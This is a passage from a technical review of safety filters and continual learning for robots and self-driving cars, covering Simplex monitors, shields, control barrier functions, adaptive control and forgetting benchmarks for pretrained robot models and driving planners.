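The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct, but they can't verify a much faster one. They run the fast program with a time limit and check whether its output is in order. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the data instead. The final result is always correct, even if the fast program has errors.

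Robot commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. If so, the command goes through, and otherwise the trusted controller takes over. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can handle.

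For a car, the trusted controller could simply brake in a straight line. From speed v with deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of braking, that is 25 metres. The learned controller may do anything that leaves at least the stopping distance between the car and a stationary obstacle. If its next command would leave less, the monitor brakes fully, so the car stops even if the learned controller has forgotten how to brake.

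According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers and updating control software on running systems, so it suits continual learning well. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies it to neural networks and can return control to the network after taking it away. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) aims for safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learner ever succeeds.

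Engineers still have to verify the trusted part. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it, that it always runs on time, and that it works correctly under the faults the engineers have assumed. If an on-board training job delays the brakes by half a second, a car at 20 m/s travels another 10 metres.

### Finding the states that are still safe

Straight-line braking needs only one formula, but for most machines engineers have to compute which states are still recoverable. A shield does this with a finite model. Suppose a toy car moves up to three cells per step and can reduce its speed by one before each move. At speed 3 with two free cells before a wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but even with full braking it moves two cells in the next step and hits the wall in the step after.

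A program finds such states by working backwards. It removes all crashed states, then removes every state in which all available actions might lead to a removed state, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that stay within the remaining states. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. SafeAdapt, which certifies a policy's weights, would need multi-step labels for a car, and the backward search also supplies these.

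Reachability analysis does the same for continuous motion. Let ℓ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the edge of the road. The value of a state x is the smallest margin the machine will have over a set period if it acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{\text{disturbances}}\;\min_{t}\;\ell(x(t)).$$

If V is positive, the machine can stay safe against every disturbance within the assumed limits. Calculating V can require a very large grid. For a car model with eight variables and 50 values for each, the grid has 39 trillion points. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, but a positive approximate value doesn't prove that the machine can stay safe.

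### Correcting an action as little as possible

A control barrier function h is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the braking car, h is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall from one step to the next:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. The filter therefore looks for the action u closest to the learned controller's proposal $u_{nom}$ that meets the condition:

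$$\min_u\; \tfrac12\|u-u_{nom}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(F(x_k,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k).$$

F is the model that predicts the next state. When the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a small computer can solve many times a second. With α = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² gets these limits:

| Gap to obstacle | h | Least braking the filter allows |
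| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 m | 20 m | None, but the car may not accelerate |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s², the assumed maximum |

The filter starts to brake early and gently, whereas a Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. If h is badly chosen, there may be no action that meets the filter's condition, and then the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if h were just the gap, a car at 20 m/s with 10 metres left would still need 9 metres after the next step, but it travels about 2 metres in that time even with full braking.

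### When the assumed limit is wrong

Now suppose the road is wet and allows only 3 m/s² of braking. From 20 m/s, the car needs 67 metres to stop. If the trusted controller starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at 15.8 m/s, or 57 km/h. The proof that the car will stop in time is still valid, but it applies only if the car can brake at 8 m/s², which it can't do on this road.

Engineers could assume 3 m/s² all the time, but the car would then have to keep 67 metres clear on dry roads too. With 25 metres clear, it could drive no faster than 44 km/h.

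*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) shows the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot that walks from flat ground onto rough terrain with unexpected ice. The robot fell with one existing backup-controller method and hit an obstacle with another. Real-DRL recalculates the trusted controller from the latest sensor readings whenever that controller takes over. With this system, the robot reached all four waypoints in 45 seconds, compared with 56 for the trusted controller alone. The guarantee requires a known limit on the gap between model and reality. Mao and colleagues accept that this limit may not hold in a snow squall, so they add a mechanism that estimates the gap and compensates for it.

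Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of a wrong assumption about grip. They trained one network to approximate V for many track shapes and for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The filter takes the assumed friction as an input, so engineers can change it without a new calculation. In simulation, the filter kept the car within the track boundaries when the assumption was right or off by no more than about 0.10. Larger errors were dangerous:

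| Actual friction | Assumed friction | Runs in which the car left the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Unlike in the braking example, too much caution also caused failures. The filter's commands suited a car with less grip than this one had, and could themselves take the car off the track.

The team then put the filter on a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time while the car was moving, and the car stayed on the track in every session. It reached 20.8 m/s and an acceleration close to 1 g. The car also stayed on the track when the assumed friction was anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00 and the actual value was 0.92.

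This is good evidence that such a filter works when engineers know the grip approximately. It is weak evidence that the filter would cope with sudden ice, because all the sessions took place on dry pavement and the team did not try the larger errors that caused failures in simulation. The network's approximation of V is also unproven, and the margin applies to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line.

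### Estimating the change while moving

Adaptive control can prove something about an unknown change if its form is known. Suppose a car has to hold a set speed against a constant push θ of unknown size, such as the effect of a slope. The speed error e changes at the rate u + θ, where u is the commanded acceleration. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the push and uses

$$u = -k\,e - \hat\theta, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \gamma\,e,$$

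where k and γ are positive numbers that engineers choose. Now consider the quantity

$$E = \tfrac12 e^2 + \frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The rate of change of E is −k e², so E never grows. The speed error therefore approaches zero over time and never exceeds √(2E), where E is computed from the starting values. For example, if the car starts at the right speed, γ is 1 per second squared and the first estimate is wrong by 1 m/s², the speed error never exceeds 1 m/s. The result involves no probability and holds while the controller is still learning θ. However, each time the slope changes, E jumps and the error can grow again.

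An error of 1 m/s may still be enough to break a speed limit. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) notes that stability and accurate tracking alone do not keep a machine within its limits, particularly early in adaptation. Researchers therefore combine adaptive control with barrier functions. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) proves that a robot can meet both its control goal and its safety limits with a buffer that shrinks towards an arbitrarily small size. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) uses the estimated model to predict what a backup controller would do, then adds a margin based on proven bounds on the estimation error.

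A controller can stay within safe limits without its estimates becoming exact. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simulated cruise control that kept a safe distance even though its estimates of the unknown resistance did not fully converge. A filter built for the worst case braked unnecessarily and left a larger gap than it needed.

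When nobody knows the form of a disturbance, a network can learn it from data. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) describes Neural-Fly, a line of work in which a drone learns typical patterns of wind force in advance and adapts to the current wind by adjusting how it combines them. A safety proof also needs a limit on the learned model's remaining error. If the model predicts 6 m/s² of braking and is wrong by at most 1 m/s², the filter should assume 5 m/s² and keep 40 metres clear at 20 m/s. Tests on dry roads cannot establish that error limit for ice.

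*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many adaptive filters assume the unknown quantity is constant, so they narrow its possible range as data arrive and never widen it again. This is dangerous if the quantity changes. After a dry summer, such a filter could have ruled out the grip of a wet road.

Their alternative keeps many candidate models and ranks them by how well they predicted the last few movements. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for every model within a chosen tolerance of the best one, so a larger tolerance makes the filter more conservative.

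In a simulation with reversing winds and an unknown payload, a drone with this filter avoided every obstacle and reached its goal from all 26 starting points. With three other adaptive filters, it succeeded from 88%, 62% and 62% of the starting points. With a worst-case filter, it was safe every time but never reached the goal. Part of the difference may come from a software choice, because the collisions happened after no action satisfied the conditions and the program used the unfiltered command instead.

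AL-Sunni and colleagues tested a safety filter with 250,000 candidate wind forces on a real drone while a fan pushed the drone towards an obstacle. The drone stayed within the safety limit in all eight flights, but broke it in six of eight with a filter that assumed no wind. The safety proof requires that at least one candidate is no more optimistic than reality, that the filter keeps this candidate, and that some action satisfies all the conditions. In the real flights, the filter used only the best-fitting candidate, which was not guaranteed to be pessimistic enough.

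### Limits that tighten when learning is too slow

A filter can also become stricter when the learner is unlikely to keep up. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares the size of a predicted change with a threshold based on past changes from which the learner recovered in time. If the ratio ρ exceeds 1, the highest risk an action may carry falls from its normal value τ₀ to

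$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda\,(\rho - 1),$$

where λ sets how strongly the limit tightens. Suppose τ₀ is 0.5, λ is 0.4, the predicted change has size 3 and the threshold is 2. Then ρ is 1.5 and the limit drops to 0.3. The filter would now replace an action with a risk of 0.4, which it would normally allow.

A broader system, which Tomashevskiy (2026) describes in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, also adjusts following distances to the expected traffic and spreads a fixed safety budget over the remaining time. These are the results for a simulated car that merges onto a motorway while traffic conditions change:

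| Method | Safety violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adaptive limits removed two-thirds of the remainder but lowered reward by another 8%. However, the system got the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that inaccurate estimates can produce the wrong limits, especially after abrupt or unfamiliar changes, which is when a car most needs the extra caution.

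It is also unclear how much the adaptation-speed idea adds to an ordinary shield. In the test of that idea alone, the violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change was 4.4% when the idea was used both to adjust training and to filter actions, 5.1% when it was used only to filter actions, and 6.9% when it was used for neither. The difference between the first two rates is not statistically significant, and filtering alone had fewer violations later on. Conditions also changed every two steps on average, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 further changes. The test therefore measures how well the car handles constant change rather than how it recovers from a single change.

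*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a third system, which does estimate conditions from the car's own experience. It forecasts conditions in later episodes and uses conformal prediction to add a margin for forecast errors. When conditions had a 30% chance of changing between episodes, the collision rate was 17.5% without safety limits, 6.7% with fixed limits and 0.2% with the full system. Without the conformal margin, it was 2.0%. The method assumes that conditions stay the same within an episode and change between episodes in a predictable pattern.

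The system also reduced collisions on road layouts it had not been trained on, from 6.2% to 0.5% at intersections and from 7.9% to 0.4% on a racetrack. The figures for a third layout, a motorway, need checking because they exactly match the averages of the paper's merging results.

Meta-learning trains a robot on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, but the robot can still take unsafe actions while it adapts. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) masks the learned policy to make unsafe actions very unlikely at all times. For example, if a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third is unsafe, a mask could cut the third to 0.1% and raise the others to 62.4% and 37.5%.

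The more often a robot acts, the smaller that probability has to be. At ten actions a second, a 0.1% chance each time would mean about 36 unsafe actions an hour. The method was designed for mobile robots, but it was tested on Frozen Lake and three simulated control tasks.

A mask can only suppress actions already identified as unsafe, and identifying them is difficult in a new task. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* derives an update that meets the constraints at every step of adaptation. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) notes that an earlier guarantee of safe exploration assumed the new task was already known.

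### Does a filter hide forgetting?

One objection to a filter is that it can hide a decline in the learned controller. The full-size car stayed on the track even though its driver was trying to leave it, so if an update made a learned controller equally bad, the record would still show no departures. The learner may also never experience the consequences of its mistakes. If the filter's assumption about grip later fails, the car would then have no competent controller to fall back on.

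The filter is there to protect people, and a pedestrian is equally safe whether the learned controller or the filter applies the brakes. Removing the filter would make forgetting easier to see, but only because forgetting could then cause accidents.

There is good reason to keep the filter running on the road, and also to test the learned controller without it somewhere harmless. Mao and colleagues ran such a test on a real four-legged robot, switching off the trusted controller in the first and twentieth 15-second episodes. By the twentieth, the learned controller had become safe by itself. It had trained on examples of the trusted controller's recoveries, so a filter can also supply training data.

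Engineers can also record how often the filter intervenes. If an update raises the rate from 1% to 5% in the same recorded situations, the controller has probably got worse. On the road, the comparison is less clear because the rate also depends on the weather and the filter's settings. In simulations by Sahin and colleagues, the same controller had an intervention rate of 92% with the most cautious friction setting and 60% with the most optimistic.

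### Errors in what the filter sees

A filter works with measured distances and speeds, which can be wrong. If the measured gap is accurate to within 3 metres and the measured speed to within 0.5 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 20 m/s should allow for 20.5 m/s. With 8 m/s² of braking, it then needs a measured gap of 26.3 + 3 = 29.3 metres instead of 25. The guarantee then holds as long as the errors always stay within these limits.

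Limits that hold only 99% of the time, such as those from conformal prediction, are much weaker. At ten measurements a second, they would fail about six times a minute on average, and the failures could all happen in the same patch of fog.

The experiments on real machines largely avoided this problem. Sahin and colleagues used high-precision satellite positioning and inertial sensors to locate their car on a track with known boundaries. AL-Sunni and colleagues tracked their drone with a motion-capture system. Neither test shows how a filter performs when a camera has to find the obstacles.

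Missing an obstacle is worse than misjudging its distance, because the filter cannot keep a safe distance from something the detector has not reported. If the detector keeps learning, it can forget how to recognise some obstacles, and the filter will then fail to act on them. Suppose an update makes a car worse at recognising cyclists. The filter would not brake for the cyclists the detector misses, so it would intervene less often and the car would appear to have improved. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the filter its own sensor that does not learn, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to solid objects without having to recognise them. Heavy snow can still cause false echoes, and braking for every one may endanger the traffic behind.

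## What happens when robots learn one task after another?

Robots that learn tasks in sequence lose most of their earlier skills unless they also train on stored examples of those skills. With enough stored examples, large pretrained models forget almost nothing, in simulation and on real robot arms. Staying safe while learning is harder. When Coursey and colleagues measured reward, forgetting and safety, no method did well on all three with every robot they tried.

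### Reward, memory and safety together

In a constrained Markov decision process, the value V of a policy π is the total reward it can expect from a starting state s, with later rewards counting for less, and $V^C$ is the same sum for costs. Coursey and colleagues let the robot's dynamics, rewards, costs and limits change from task to task. While it learns task τ, the robot should solve

$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s)\ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s)-\varepsilon,\qquad V^{C,(\kappa)}_\pi(s)\le d^{(\kappa)}.$$

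Here $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy for an earlier task κ, and ε is the tolerance for forgetting. The limit d on expected cost also applies to the current task, and it can permit regular violations. Suppose each step above a speed limit costs 1 and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. A robot that speeds on one step in twenty then has an expected cost of 0.05/0.01 = 5, so d = 5 allows it to speed at this rate indefinitely.

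Coursey and colleagues built three simulated tests:

- **Cheetah.** A two-legged runner earns reward for speed but should stay below 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back, for eight stretches in all.
- **Ant.** A four-legged robot loses and regains its two front or two back legs on the same schedule, with a limit of 2.6 metres per second.
- **Arm.** A robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 if the mug lies on its side.

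The arm tasks are deliberately easy because, in early experiments, this family of algorithms couldn't reliably solve most of the standard benchmark's ten tasks in the available time, even without a mug in the way.

The team compared eight algorithms. Plain PPO doesn't account for costs or earlier tasks. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID add a limit on cost. Two others add elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or replay to PPO but don't account for costs. The last two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are new. They use EWC and take some account of cost.

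Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward at each step, then trains with the usual EWC penalty. Ignoring the small penalty for effort, a cheetah running at 4 metres per second gets a reward of 4 − 5 = −1 per step, while one that stays just below the limit gets about 3.2. Speeding would give a higher reward only above 8.2 metres per second. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but changes which weights EWC protects. It divides each recorded step's contribution to a weight's importance by one plus that step's cost, so the weights behind high-cost behaviour can change more easily.

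These are the averages for five of the algorithms, over all tasks and five runs with different random seeds:

| Robot and algorithm | Final reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Cheetah, CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Cheetah, CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| Cheetah, PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Cheetah, Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
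| Ant, PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Ant, CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Ant, CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Ant, PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Ant, Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Arm, PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| Arm, CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Arm, CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Arm, PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Arm, Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

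Forgetting is the drop in reward (or success, for the arm) between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit to it, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning. Total cost covers all of training, including the mistakes a robot makes before it has learned anything.

On the ant, Safe EWC cut the total cost by 97% compared with plain PPO and earned 18% less reward. Much of the lost reward could only be earned by breaking the speed limit, and CPO and CPPO-PID earned about as much as Safe EWC. Forgetting was low for nearly every algorithm because most ants were still improving late in the sequence, so they often did better when they returned to a task than when they had left it. On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost of all eight algorithms and forgot much less than CPO.

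The goals conflict in the arm test. CPO completed the tasks 85% of the time but kept tipping the mug. Safe EWC had little more than a third of CPO's cost but succeeded only 14% of the time. Its penalty may have been too harsh, because it takes 450 points off the reward at every step while the mug is on its side. The arm can avoid that by staying away from the mug, and therefore from the goal. CPPO-PID has an excellent forgetting score only because it never learned the tasks. Costs also varied so much on this test that small differences mean little. For plain PPO, the standard deviation was more than twice the mean.

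It is hard to tell how much EWC contributed to these results. Coursey and colleagues did not test the reward penalty without EWC, and on the cheetah, adding EWC alone to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242. They also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of the reward, and the results were identical to those of PPO with EWC, including the standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but identical figures indicate that it had no effect at all. The recorded costs are fixed numbers by the time the algorithm adjusts the weights, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change its slope.

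### Why violations jump when the rule stays the same

CPO's safety costs rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, even though the rule about the mug never changed. The arm had probably learned movements that happened to turn off the tap without touching the mug, and had no separate rule about mugs to carry over. A new goal requires new movements, and CPO learns which of them hit the mug by trying them. The runners face a similar problem whenever they lose a leg.

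Safe EWC showed no such jump on the arm, but the arm also seldom finished its task, so it had fewer chances to knock something over. A safety filter would not need to relearn the rule for each task, but none of the eight algorithms used one.

A limit on average cost does little to prevent these jumps, because a burst of violations just after a change barely affects an average over a million steps. The algorithms were also given the time each task began, which EWC needs to save the old weights at the right moment. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect. Replay, the obvious alternative to EWC, exhausted a computer's 256 gigabytes of memory on the ant and the arm.

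### Large pretrained models forget less

The robots above learned from scratch by trial and error. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, train it further on recorded robot movements, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they want. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, such models typically aren't updated after this training. The review lists forgetting and the danger of deploying untested updates among the obstacles to further learning.

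Most evidence on how these models forget comes from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Its four suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot picks up the same black bowl from ten different places. In LIBERO-Object, it puts ten different groceries in a basket, and in LIBERO-Goal, it does ten different things with the same objects. LIBERO-10 mixes longer tasks in different scenes. Early studies used small networks trained from scratch, and these forgot heavily.

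*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compared two pretrained models with 3 billion parameters, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small policies with 15 to 26 million. All of them learned the tasks in each suite one after another, with replay. The table, which omits LIBERO-10, shows the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after the model trained on later tasks.

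| Share of each old task's data in memory | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 10 to 26 |
| 2% | 12 | 18 | 46 to 52 |
| 0.2% | 58 | 75 | 60 to 78 |

The pretrained models needed less replay, but they still needed some. Without replay, Pi0 lost 70 points on LIBERO-Object and GR00T lost 75. EWC made little difference, with losses of 61 points for Pi0 and 77 for GR00T.

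Model size alone explains part of the resistance to forgetting. A full-size Pi0 trained from scratch also forgot nothing with 20% replay, although its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the pretrained version. With that much replay, pretraining mainly helped the model learn, and it reduced forgetting when the replay memory was small.

Lost skills also came back quickly with retraining. The researchers took the vision and language part of Pi0 after training on another task and retrained the model on the old one. It regained its former peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, whereas a small policy needed 33% to 187%. This helps engineers who notice the loss and still have the demonstrations, but the robot fails at the task until they retrain it.

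### Are the new tasks too close to the old ones?

The LIBERO tasks that involve picking up a bowl from ten places don't test a robot's memory very hard. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that LIBERO tasks are too similar to each other and may overlap with the pretraining data. They also point out that earlier experiments leaked information about later tasks. Models output movements on a normalised scale, and those experiments set the scale using data from all the tasks, including ones the robot had yet to learn.

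They therefore used a pair of real robot arms to collect 4,000 demonstrations of ten varied tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack, folding a T-shirt and packing a bag. They trained π0.5, a newer relative of Pi0 with 2.7 billion parameters, and scored each attempt out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps.

| Training method | Five one-arm tasks: final score | Change on earlier tasks | Five two-arm tasks: final score | Change on earlier tasks |
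| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In sequence, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In sequence, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that real data cause more forgetting than simulations had suggested. That comparison is a little unfair, because the LIBERO simulations that showed little forgetting all used replay. Without replay, Pi0 and GR00T lost 56 to 76 points in simulation, close to the 69 to 81 points lost on real data. With replay, forgetting nearly vanished in both settings, and storing just 2% of the data was enough for the one-arm tasks. The results from the varied real tasks, which come from a single random seed, therefore mostly confirm those from simulation.

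The settings still matter a lot. When only one training step in twenty used old data, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points. When half the steps did, the old skills even improved, but the robot learned new ones less well. The scale that converts the robot's outputs into movements also has to stay fixed. If an output of 0.5 means 5 centimetres in one task and 10 in the next, the same output moves the arm twice as far. Keeping the scale from the first task worked best.

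Training on one-arm tasks also suppressed the outputs for the idle arm, so two-arm skills deteriorated badly when the robot alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by replaying more often and drawing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples. After all ten tasks, the average loss was 2.7 points.

*Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity between tasks can make remembering harder, contrary to the assumption behind the worry about similar tasks. Of 80 pairs of tasks from LIBERO-Goal, where the objects stay the same and only the instruction changes, five caused an average drop of about 20 points and the other 75 caused almost none. For example, a robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, then learned to put the bowl on a plate. When asked to do the first task again, it started grabbing the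 bowl.

A linear model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has to turn the lid of one jar anticlockwise (+1) and the lid of a very similar jar clockwise (−1). The first jar has the input (1, 0) and the second (0.996, 0.087), only five degrees away. Training on the first jar gives the weights (1, 0). Training on the second moves them to about (−0.99, −0.17), which changes the output for the first jar from +1 to −0.99, so the robot now turns that lid the wrong way. If the inputs had been at right angles, training on the second jar wouldn't have changed the output for the first. One weight setting fits both jars, but its length is about 23. The linear theory's guarantee that forgetting stays between 0 and 1 assumes a length of at most 1.

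Du and colleagues call the old examples that prevent such mix-ups memory anchors. They find them in three steps before training on a new task:

1. Find the new examples that the current policy represents in much the same way as old ones.
2. Among these, keep the ones where the policy's own action differs strongly from the demonstrated one.
3. Retrieve the old examples most similar to them.

The first tests of the idea used small policies trained from scratch. Barring the top 10% of anchors from a replay memory of 1,000 examples raised forgetting on LIBERO-Goal from 5 to 40 points, although the memory stayed the same size. With a smaller memory of 1% of the old data, reserving a tenth of the space for anchors reduced forgetting from 18 to 11 points. Average forgetting did not clearly improve in the other three suites, where scenes or objects differ more between tasks.

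Pretraining did not protect against these conflicts. With the 1% memory, π0.5 lost 45 points on LIBERO-Goal, more than twice as much as the small policy, and anchors reduced the loss only to 35 points. These results seem to contradict the earlier LIBERO study, in which a similar small policy lost 71 points on the same suite with a 2% memory. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues draw fresh replay examples before each new task, while the earlier study reused the same ones. The small policies in that study may therefore have been easy to outperform.

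The team then ran a test with three real jars of the same shape. One lid turned anticlockwise, one turned clockwise and one lifted straight off. The robot could tell the jars apart by their labels and lid textures. With ordinary random replay, it used the first jar's movement on the second jar in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 with anchors. Ordinary replay had protected the old skill at the expense of the new one. Overall success across the three jars was 1.7 times as high with anchors, and a second test with three ways to fold a sweater showed the same gain.

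In an early round of data collection, the lighting differed slightly between jars, and random replay worked very well. The problem appeared only once the researchers made the lighting uniform. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the two-weight example, because different lighting moves the inputs further apart.

Pretraining therefore reduces the amount of replay a robot needs but does not eliminate forgetting. A benchmark can be too easy either because its tasks are alike or because they look different. A car that moves from France to Britain faces the same kind of conflict as the robot with the jars. Anchors save less memory than they seem to, because engineers have to keep all the old data and search it for anchors before every new task.

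### Ninety-six robots, one task at a time

A fleet can collect experience much faster than a single robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes up to 96 two-armed robots that improve a shared policy from their own attempts. The researchers first trained Pi0 on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

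When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains more often on what the robots did there. Failed actions never serve as examples. The researchers tested each final policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
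| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

These are large gains on real machines, but the number of trials limits what one can promise. Two failures in 120 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%.

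More experience sometimes made performance worse. With only eight robots, stool assembly and phone packing ended up worse than before fleet training began. With 16 robots and no search for moments similar to the failures, phone packing fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, even though the policy trained only on successful attempts.

A theorem in the paper seems to rule this out, but only for a single, small enough update on data from the current policy. It guarantees that such an update on successful attempts raises the expected success rate, and that favouring stages where robots often fail raises it further. The real system took many steps on attempts from older versions of the policy and sent new weights to the robots every 500 steps, so a fleet operator would still have to test each version.

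The study did not test whether the robots kept old skills. Each task had its own policy, trained in a separate run, and the main results cover only that task. A policy that succeeds at packing phones 98.3% of the time may have lost any of Pi0's other skills. The memory holds only a moving window of recent successes, without the original demonstrations. If the fleet packed one phone model in spring and another in summer, the spring examples would eventually drop out, and nothing in the training data would preserve that skill.

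## Do updates make deployed driving software better or worse?

Updates can easily make driving software worse, and the usual measure of forgetting can miss the damage. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) put two driving planners through 24 series of updates, and none produced a planner measurably better than the one it started with. The updates were simulated, so this is evidence about training methods, not about any company's cars.

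The ContinualDrive benchmark covers only planning. A planner takes the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route, and outputs the path the car should follow. The planner PlanTF has 2 million weights and starts from a version the researchers trained. Diffusion Planner has 6 million weights and starts from its official published version. These starting versions stand in for the deployed checkpoint.

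The new data come from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs. Li and colleagues sorted 413,939 training samples into seven groups, named after situations such as following another car, waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic. The planner learns one group after another by imitating the recorded driver. The researchers compared four ways of updating it:

- **Full fine-tuning** changes all the weights.
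- **Adapters** are small added layers, with less than 2% as many weights as the planner. Only these layers change.
- **Adapters with replay** also train on 512 stored samples from each group already learned.
- **Adapters with gradient projection** remove the part of each training step that would interfere most with earlier groups.

Each combination of planner and method ran three times: twice in the same order with different random seeds, and once in reverse order.

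In the main closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds in each of 64 scenarios and gets a score between 0 and 1. Eight scenarios come from each of the seven groups, and the other eight are high-speed scenarios that the updates never include. The scores below are averages over the seven groups, from runs in which other road users repeat their recorded movements.

### A loss that backward transfer misses

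Backward transfer measures loss from the score just after learning a task, but someone who has to decide whether to release an update needs a comparison with the version now in service. Let Q(i, j) be the score on group j after i updates, so that Q(0, j) is the deployed checkpoint's score. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$\frac17\sum_{j=1}^{7}\big[Q(7,j)-Q(0,j)\big] = \frac17\sum_{j=1}^{7}\big[Q(j,j)-Q(0,j)\big] + \frac17\sum_{j=1}^{6}\big[Q(7,j)-Q(j,j)\big].$$

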